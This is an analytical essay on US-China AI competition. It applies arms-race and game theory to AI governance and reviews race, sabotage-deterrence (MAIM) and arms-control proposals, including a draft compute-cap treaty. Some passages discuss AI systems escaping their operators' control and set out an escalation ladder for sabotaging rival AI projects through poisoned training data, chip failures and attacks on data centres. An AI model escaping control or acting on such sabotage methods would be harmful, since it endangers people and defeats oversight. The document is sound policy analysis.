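# Arms Races, Network Effects and International Cooperation on AI Development

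## Arms races, network effects and four simple games

International cooperation on AI development means any arrangement in which governments coordinate how they, or the companies in their territory, build and test advanced artificial intelligence. Writers on whether such arrangements can last draw on two bodies of thought about international politics. One is about arms races, in which rival states build up weapons because they fear each other. The other is about how trade, supply chains and shared technical standards make states depend on each other. These writers reach opposite conclusions, partly because they have different agreements in mind and partly because they describe the rivalry with different models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

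The main competitors are the United States and China. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on those two, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-player model on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are immensely concentrated. Private companies build most of the AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and Alibaba in China, so a government that signs an agreement must also bind its firms.

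### What governments could agree on

One modest step would be for governments to promise to warn each other when an AI system causes an accident or escapes its operators' control. A warning would embarrass the sender and perhaps reveal a secret, but it wouldn't restrict the sender's AI programme. Common testing standards go further, since each government would require its developers to run the same checks before releasing a system, and someone would have to decide whose checks to use. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a variant in which a "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that let outsiders tell military AI systems from civilian ones.

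Limits on training would restrict development itself, for instance by capping the computing power a developer may use while a system learns from data. Each party would give up something its rival might secretly keep, so each needs verification, a means of checking that the others comply. The strictest option is a complete halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technology, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, observe that most critics of the idea call it infeasible because a state that stops while its rival continues falls behind, so no state will stop.

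A government's willingness to report accidents is therefore poor evidence of its willingness to stop training. Sharing incident warnings mostly requires a working channel and some candour, whereas a training cap has to hold even when governments are tempted to cheat.

### Four terms

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up because the other does, and neither ends up safer. Something similar happens at a concert when the front row stands up and the people behind have to stand to see over them, until everyone is standing with no better view than before. The American and Soviet pursuit of the hydrogen bomb is an international example. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes how American advisers disagreed over a crash programme to build the bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates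 thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

Competition over AI may or may not fit this definition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contrasts people who see a winner-take-all contest, in which the loser faces utter subordination, with people who see an ordinary technological race that countries run for economic and strategic reasons. It also cites the researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued that the United States and China were not yet in a real race, despite the prevailing narrative.

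A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe and provoke a response. A driver who buys a heavier car for protection makes crashes more dangerous for people in lighter cars, some of whom then buy heavier cars too. Jervis gives the example of the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British saw it only as an offensive weapon. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges this view half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked the threat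 their own fleet posed to Germany.

An arms race is one response to the security dilemma, but scholars disagree about how regularly it follows. Jervis argues that the pressure the dilemma puts on a state depends above all on how badly that state would suffer if a rival took advantage of it. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, but Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, sees much less variation, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete because of it.

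A product, standard or agreement has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more users join. A messaging app is useless to someone whose friends do not have it, and becomes more useful with each friend who installs it. Standard shipping containers work the same way across borders. A container that fits the cranes at only one port is of little use, but it becomes more valuable to shippers as more ports install matching cranes.

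Interdependence means that two sides rely on each other, so a break would harm both, though not always equally. A café and the bakery that supplies it would both lose from a quarrel, but the bakery would lose more if it had no other customer and the café could buy elsewhere. Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip plants, and the countries that buy its chips depend on each other in this way. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in Paris in which the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The reasoning is easy to follow, because a state that has lost access to a supply has less to lose from a fight over its source, but a ruling in a simulation doesn't measure China's intentions.

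### The prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number showing how much a player values a result. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. In the tables that follow, State 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

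| | State 2 restrains itself | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State 1 races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, so State 1 doesn't need to guess what State 2 will do. State 2 reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

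Trust does not solve this problem, because State 1 would gain by racing even if it were certain that State 2 would keep a promise of restraint. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, models AI development as this game and calls the game a foundational barrier to cooperation where no third party enforces agreements. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, accepts the model for building nuclear weapons but rejects it for AI. In its example, an arsenal costs 1 to build, and a state that builds first can take 2 from its opponent. A state that builds alone therefore gains 1, and its opponent loses 2. If both build, each loses 1, which is worse for both than if neither had built.

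Repetition can change the result. Suppose the two states in the table choose again every year, and each values a year's payoff at a fraction *w* of the payoff a year earlier. Permanent mutual restraint is worth 3/(1 − *w*) to each. A state that breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and then, because its rival races in reply, 2 in every later year, for a total of 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is worth more if the states care enough about the future, which here means that *w* exceeds one half. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) sets out how such reciprocity can lead to cooperation, and stresses that the players must be able to tell cooperation from defection. The calculation also assumes endless rounds, which AI competition may not have. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats the arrival of artificial general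 intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, as a single event that ends the game. In that case, a state that expects to win has little reason to fear later punishment.

### The trust dilemma

Jervis takes his other game from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so a hunter leaves only because he suspects that someone else will, and voicing that suspicion makes the others more likely to leave too. Writers on AI often call this game a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and prefers racing if it does not.

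| | State 2 restrains itself | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State 1 races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs for mutual restraint and racing alone are swapped relative to the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are now both stable, so State 1's choice depends on what it expects State 2 to do. Let *q* be State 1's estimate of the probability that State 2 restrains itself. The expected payoff is 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* for restraint and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* for racing, so restraint is the better choice when *q* is above one half.

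The threshold depends on the payoffs. If holding back alone would ruin a state, giving it a payoff of −2 instead of 1, restraint is the better choice only when the other side is more than 80% likely to hold back too, even though both states still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. This helps explain why Jervis emphasizes the fear of exploitation. He concludes that cooperation becomes more likely when states gain more from it, lose less if a partner defects, gain less from defecting themselves, suffer more from a mutual race, or expect each other to cooperate.

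Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. They reason that a state would race for it only if it expected a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all rivals, including their nuclear deterrents. But that expectation would also give rivals a motive to attack the project before it succeeded. If the expectation were correct, a system outside its makers' control would be stronger than any army, and whoever did control the system could overthrow democratic government at home. Because of these dangers, each state would rather not race, provided the other also holds back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives illustrative payoffs with the same order: 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, between 3 and 0 for a mutual race, and 0 for holding back alone.

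Even on these assumptions, whether a state holds back depends on what it believes about its rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If the government regards Chinese dominance as at least as bad as loss of control, it builds. If it put the Chinese risk at 5%, it would stop, by the same reasoning.

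In the model by Abraham and colleagues, which game applies depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating outweighs the shared danger it creates. They call the cooperative case a coordination game, but its payoffs are ranked in the same order as those of the trust dilemma above.

### The coordination game and chicken

In a coordination game proper, each side mainly wants to make the same choice as the others, even if they disagree about which choice is best. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together in either one than alone in their favourite. Two governments choosing between technical standards A and B face the same problem.

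| | State 2 adopts A | State 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 adopts A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 adopts B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both have adopted A, State 2 would prefer that both use B, but if it switches alone its payoff falls from 2 to 0. Neither state has a motive to cheat in secret, because a standard is useful only when others can see and match it. They disagree instead about which standard to adopt in the first place. State 1 should adopt A if it thinks State 2 is more than 40% likely to do so, while State 2 should adopt A only if it thinks State 1 is more than 60% likely to do so. Each therefore has an incentive to commit early and publicly to the standard it prefers, but if they commit to different standards, both get nothing. When there are many states, network effects make the standard that already has more users even more attractive.

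In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Suppose each gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. Each wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so a player gains by convincing its opponent that it will not swerve. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the usual international example. An AI version would be a standoff in which one government threatens to attack a rival's data centres unless the rival stops a project.

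### Which game fits which agreement

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models behave in strategic situations. It matches races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, the adoption of safe practices with the trust dilemma, and standard-setting with coordination. In the paper's data, 604 of 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks involved strategic interaction between several parties, and these fitted about three games each on average, which suggests that the matches are loose. The AI model GPT-5.1 sorted the entries under deliberately inclusive rules, which probably raised the average.

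A more basic reason to expect overlap is that one agreement can contain several games. Governments that negotiate a common safety test must first pick the test, which is a coordination problem. Each must then run it, which causes some delay, and a developer that skips the test can gain on one that does not. Running the test may be a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how harmful the delay is and how much the government fears an unsafe system.

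Officials may also fail to consider all four cells of the table. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It ranks the results if only Britain builds, if only Russia builds and if both build, and recommends building, but it never mentions the possibility that neither side builds.

For AI, the questions are which game describes each kind of agreement, given what governments believe about the gains and dangers, and whether network ties between the rivals change the payoffs enough to turn one game into another. If a state that races alone in the prisoner's dilemma above loses trade worth 2, its payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. The game becomes a trust dilemma, in which restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than 50% likely to show restraint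 too. But the rival might control a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that others cannot soon replace, and could use it against a state that had held back. Being left behind would then be worse, and a state would want the other side's restraint to be far more than 50% likely before holding back itself.

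## The view that rivals in an AI arms race will not restrain each other

Some writers think that the fear of being left behind will outweigh the ties between rivals. They argue in four steps: advanced AI may bring a decisive advantage, no state can accept a rival having it first, neither side can trust the other's promise to hold back, and so a state can be safe only if it leads. The best-known version is *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. The series was reportedly influential in US policy circles. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept the first three steps but replace the fourth with the threat of sabotage.

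### The decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner illustrates the first step with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost at least 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. He argues that superintelligence would give a state billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would matter as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

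He thinks the advantage would extend even to nuclear weapons, the usual reason for believing that one great power cannot conquer another. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

James Fearon, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, rejects this step, arguing that nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, isolated computer networks and other ways of delivering a warhead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly finds that drone attacks on missile launchers could leave dozens of warheads in working order. Missile defences also take time to build. The forum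 post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Trump administration's estimate of three years for its Golden Dome shield, which is long enough for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished system.

Fearon's case seems stronger for the first years after a breakthrough. An attack that disabled 98% of an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave 12, and few governments would accept losing a dozen cities to win. The argument is less secure over a longer period, because it relies on listing the methods an attacker might use, and Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would invent methods nobody has thought of.

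A state may also need a large lead in AI to dominate a rival. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI systems ranked by level of capability. Perhaps a state at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The case for racing depends on a one-level lead being enough at some point in the ranking. Large leads may be hard to win, because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, followers can train their systems on the leader's outputs, and spies can steal the finished model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the top level stops the most capable state attackers, AI companies are generally at level two or three.

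Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. They then suppose that the winner cannot count on dominating the loser. This lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, so a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. The numbers are only illustrative, but the change shows how much the race view depends on what the winner stands to gain.

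Aschenbrenner agrees that leads erode, and warns that China could steal the key methods or the models themselves. He concludes that American companies should tighten security at their laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue instead, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that the gap between the United States and China may be only months but could widen suddenly once AI systems do AI research without people, a process they call an intelligence recursion. If the recursion made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would soon amount to five years of progress at the old pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the faster such a process ran, the more likely its makers would be to lose control of it, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

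Governments may act on a belief in decisive advantage even if it is wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Fearon's doubts make restraint easier only if the people who control the weapons share them.

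### Being first and using AI widely

Jeffrey Ding and other scholars treat AI as a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, many industries can use for many tasks. Such technologies tend to bring benefits slowly. A factory owner who bought an electric motor gained little until he had rearranged his machines and retrained his workers. On this view, a country benefits most when a large share of its firms and public bodies adopt the technology, so being the first to invent it matters less.

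*Against racing to AGI* reports that Ding and Allan Dafoe, writing in 2023 about the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, considered it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance. Military strength would still depend mainly on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which have to be manufactured, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

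In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a related argument about national strength in general. He compares AI competition to both a sprint and a marathon. Success in the marathon depends on net benefit, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A state that wins the sprint could fall behind a more careful rival if it then suffers AI failures that spread through its infrastructure and supply chains. Jackson writes that even "modest advantages in resilience and risk management" might let the rival pull ahead.

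Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would speed up its own adoption. Automated engineers would solve robotics, robots would build more robot factories, and economic growth might reach tens of percent a year. An economy that grew by 30% a year for a decade would be almost 14 times its original size, while one that grew by 3% would be about a third larger. If AI could do this, the gap between invention and use would shrink, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide to AI's adoption. The dispute therefore depends on whether AI can accelerate construction, manufacturing and the reorganisation of armies as much as research, since faster research alone would be broadly consistent with Ding's account.

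### What China is competing for

The second step of the race argument requires a rival whose victory would be intolerable. Aschenbrenner most fears a dictator with superintelligence. Robotic police that always obeyed could remove the risk of a coup or revolt, and AI surveillance could search every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He argues that past dictatorships ended but this one might not. Hendrycks and Khoja's case does not depend on the type of government. They point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

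It is less clear that China is trying to get there first. *Against racing to AGI* reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is sceptical about the race, found no support for that idea in public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that, in both countries, governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and across borders, and developers released many frontier models for anyone to download. A government that expected AI to decide who ruled the world would probably not have allowed those releases.

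*Beyond the AI arms race*, a July 2026 commentary from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, says that the US and Chinese governments measure leadership in AI differently. The US government looks at computing scale, stock-market value and benchmark scores. The Chinese government looks at how deeply public services and industries have adopted the technology, and puts particular emphasis on governing its use. If this is right, China's policy roughly follows Ding's account of where the benefits lie. However, the commentary is weak evidence about China's own plans, because the research behind it covers documents from international bodies such as the African Union and the G20.

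Aschenbrenner, who expects a race, granted in 2024 that American companies had bet far more on large AI systems than Chinese ones had, but he expected the Chinese leadership to change course once AI revenues and capabilities made the stakes obvious. He also thought China would have the means to catch up. In a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, and he estimated that Chinese AI chips cost only two to three times as much as American ones for the same performance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Americans should assume Chinese security analysts are just as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones are.

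This is a sensible warning against relying on a rival's present intentions. A country that builds data centres and power stations to spread AI through its economy could later use them to train more powerful systems. But the warning would apply whatever China did, so it isn't evidence that China is racing now. Judging by the public record of 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government seems to be pursuing wide use of AI rather than racing. That record doesn't settle what Chinese companies want, or what the government would do if it came to believe that an American breakthrough was near. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that an American sprint could itself create that belief.

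### Broken promises and the Manhattan Project proposal

Aschenbrenner thinks that even if both governments still preferred mutual restraint, a treaty would fail because "breakout", a sudden dash by one party to build what the treaty forbids, would be too easy. He compares two kinds of nuclear agreement. In the 1980s the superpowers cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a party that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. If both had gone down to zero, a few hundred warheads would have given the cheat a monopoly. Agreed restraint on superintelligence would resemble an agreement to go to zero if a lead of a few months were decisive. Each side would then be tempted to cheat and would know that the other was too.

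This argument depends on the claim that a lead of months is enough for a state to dominate its rivals. If it needs a lead of several years, the others have time to notice a violation and respond, and a nuclear arms agreement involving thousands of warheads becomes the closer comparison.

Aschenbrenner's alternative is a "healthy lead" for an alliance of democracies, perhaps of two years. He argues that the leader could use some of that time to work on safety. If American developers were 24 months ahead and paused for six to check a dangerous system, they would still be 18 months ahead. With a lead of two months, the same pause would put them four months behind, so they would probably skip it. He leaves room for an agreement after the race, once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would offer China and others non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits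 if they accepted limits on the spread of the technology.

US government bodies have adopted parts of this reasoning. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Against racing to AGI* notes that AI companies use the argument too. OpenAI has opposed some rules, including restrictions on training with copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. The companies would gain from lighter regulation whether or not China was racing, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

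Hendrycks and colleagues share the fear of a rival's monopoly but oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. The original project could be hidden in the desert, but satellites would quickly spot a giant computing site, and a large fraction of the new project's top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. For the plan to work, China must not sabotage the site, the United States must stay ahead, its researchers must keep control of the AI, and the AI must then produce a weapon that overcomes all rivals. If each of these had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the plan would succeed about 24% of the time. In most of the other cases, they expect a dangerous escalation between the two countries, or worse.

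### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states should instead rely on the threat to disable each other's projects. The states' motive, which Katzke and Futerman also describe, is that a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not its makers kept control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists in rough form because AI projects are easy to spy on and damage.

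The threats escalate in stages. A state would begin with espionage, such as reading a company's internal messages. It would then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders to tamper with training data or hackers to make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power supplies would follow, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities. The targeted state could try to protect its project by burying the data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

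*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a voluntary halt, or a treaty without force behind it, would probably achieve little, since each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. It still leaves room for agreements. It proposes that rivals make their ladders of escalation clear to each other, place data centres far from cities, and permit inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept those inspections.

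| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **What a state threatens** | To destroy the attacker's society in return | To disable the rival's AI project before it succeeds |
| **What triggers the response** | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| **Why a rival should believe the threat** | Enough warheads would survive a first strike | Data centres and company networks are hard to protect |

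Losing an AI project is a much milder punishment than nuclear retaliation. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), makes this objection. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the commentary points out that a state that gives up its project loses essentially the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so a state might as well try. Suppose a project costs 1, success is worth 20, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. The average return is 2, which is more than the cost, so the gamble is worth taking. If failure also brought a loss of 1,000, as nuclear retaliation might, the gamble would lose about 900 on average.

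Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop the project altogether. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn its intentions. This is a more modest claim than the original analogy suggests, and they hope only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can build a more stable arrangement.

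Progress towards superintelligence happens inside computers, so the trigger for an attack would be harder to see than a nuclear explosion. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold writes that a state might miss a real breakthrough and find itself dominated, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack without cause. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier tripwire.

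They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly where the line is, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This comparison supports their view less than they think, because everyone would notice a national blackout. With secret AI research, rivals would be uncertain about what the other side had done as well as where the line was.

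*Whether the threat is credible.* Threats at the bottom of the ladder are easy to believe because intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology companies, and a sabotaged training run may look like an ordinary fault. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney object that retaliation would be less reliable and attackers harder to identify than in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this irrelevant, since sabotage is meant to come before any attack and works whether or not the victim learns who did it.

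The most severe steps in escalation are a bigger problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the security of leading projects to improve, partly because AI systems will find and fix flaws in their own software. If cyberattacks stopped working, a state would have to threaten missile strikes on the territory of a nuclear power, over a project whose success was still uncertain. A rival might doubt that threat until the missiles were launched. Better algorithms and training spread over many sites would eventually leave no single data centre worth attacking. A third country could also destabilise the standoff. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with a weak AI programme of its own, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing from the leaders.

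MAIM's proponents argue that most of these dangers come from the attempt to build superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They say frightened states would consider sabotage anyway, and that a clear escalation ladder with some inspections would be safer than improvised attacks. This is a good reason to discuss thresholds in advance, but a weaker reason to rely on the threats themselves, because making them more effective means placing agents and malicious software inside a rival's most sensitive projects, which could look like preparation for an attack.

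Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the fear that makes states want to strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, concentrate on resilience. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, in which a country whose forces could survive a first strike had less need to launch at the first alarm. Similarly, a state that expected its economy, AI industry and nuclear forces to withstand a rival's breakthrough could accept coming second for a while, and would not have to choose between racing and sabotage because of an uncertain intelligence report.

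## The view that arms control can stop an AI race

Arms control is agreement between rivals to limit how they build, test, hold or use weapons. Its supporters accept much of the case for racing, including that superintelligence could upset the balance between nuclear powers and that neither the United States nor China can ignore what the other is doing. But they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union also feared each other, and still signed treaties that limited their arsenals.

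Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to AI. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, because advocates of racing assume it, and try to show that a race would then defeat its own purpose.

### How a race could defeat itself

The argument's second assumption is that governments understand what superintelligence could do and put their own survival first. The argument also needs a very sudden jump in capability, because if progress were gradual, rivals could keep pace, or could see defeat coming and interfere in time.

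On these assumptions, a race could start a war. A nuclear power that feared for its deterrent might attack American data centres or chip plants with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, betting that the United States would not reply with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a leading state to avoid this. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the leader would have no reason to race either. The leader might hide its project, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rivals might not attack because they thought they could still win, but in a race that close the leader would have no time for safety.

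This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build a two-year lead. The more comfortable the lead, the stronger the rival's motive to attack.

The race would also make it harder to keep control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is more likely if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, because only very rapid improvement could put one state so far ahead. Safety methods that worked on a weaker system might then fail on a much stronger one, and there would be little time to invent new methods.

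Even a state that kept control of its AI system could lose its democracy, because the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign armies. Racing adds to this risk because developers would work quickly and in secret, without public oversight.

The argument about control seems the firmest of the three, since it follows from the speed that a decisive advantage requires. The argument about war is less certain, because an attacker would have to fear an unfinished project more than nuclear retaliation. The doubts about whether states would carry out threats of sabotage apply here too. The argument about democracy is a problem for Americans who want to race in order to defend it, but it may not worry a leader who expects to be in charge.

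In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the assumption that a small lead would bring military domination, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. If he is right, states lose their main reason both to race and to sign a treaty. They could still compete over AI for ordinary economic and military gains, but Katzke and Futerman's case for a treaty covers only superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because outsiders can hardly tell its military uses from its civilian ones.

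### How much trust restraint requires

These dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma, which Katzke and Futerman illustrate with payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is again the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*, so restraint is better when *q* is above one ninth, or about 11%. Because this threshold is so low, checks on compliance could be far from perfect and a treaty would rarely need enforcing.

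The threshold is low because, in these payoffs, being left behind is only slightly worse than a mutual race. Their other example is also a trust dilemma, but its threshold is much higher. In it, an American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. Suppose survival is worth 1, and both loss of control and Chinese dominance are worth 0. If the government builds first, its expected payoff is 0.9. If it holds back, its expected payoff is *q*, the probability that China also holds back. It should therefore hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will too.

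The second example also shows why it matters whether states agree on how great the danger is. A government that put the risk of losing control at 30% would hold back if it were 70% sure its rival would too, while one that put the risk at 1% would need to be 99% sure. If these two governments were rivals, the more worried one would have reason to doubt the other's promises, and might race even though it feared the technology more.

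Leaders have shown little sign so far of sharing the fear. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in September 2026, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The party-owned Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei wanted to keep the United States ahead, so these reactions don't show how either government would respond to a more even-handed offer. But both responses were about who would lead, and Katzke and Futerman accept that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

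### What the proposals would limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In July 2026 a group of forecasters published a scenario called Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. That month 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei published his essay.

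| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would act first | How it would be enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft treaty** | The computation used in training, and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks |
| **Plan A** | The capability of new AI systems | The United States and China | Mutual audits of data centres |
| **Amodei's essay** | How fast companies improve their models | AI companies in democracies | Outside evaluators in each company, and later laws |
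| **Employees' letter** | Nothing yet | The US government | It asks for tools that could make limits possible |

The draft treaty bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would already have covered some of the leading models of 2025. Owners would have to move a cluster to a monitored site if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and roughly two years to perform 10²⁴.

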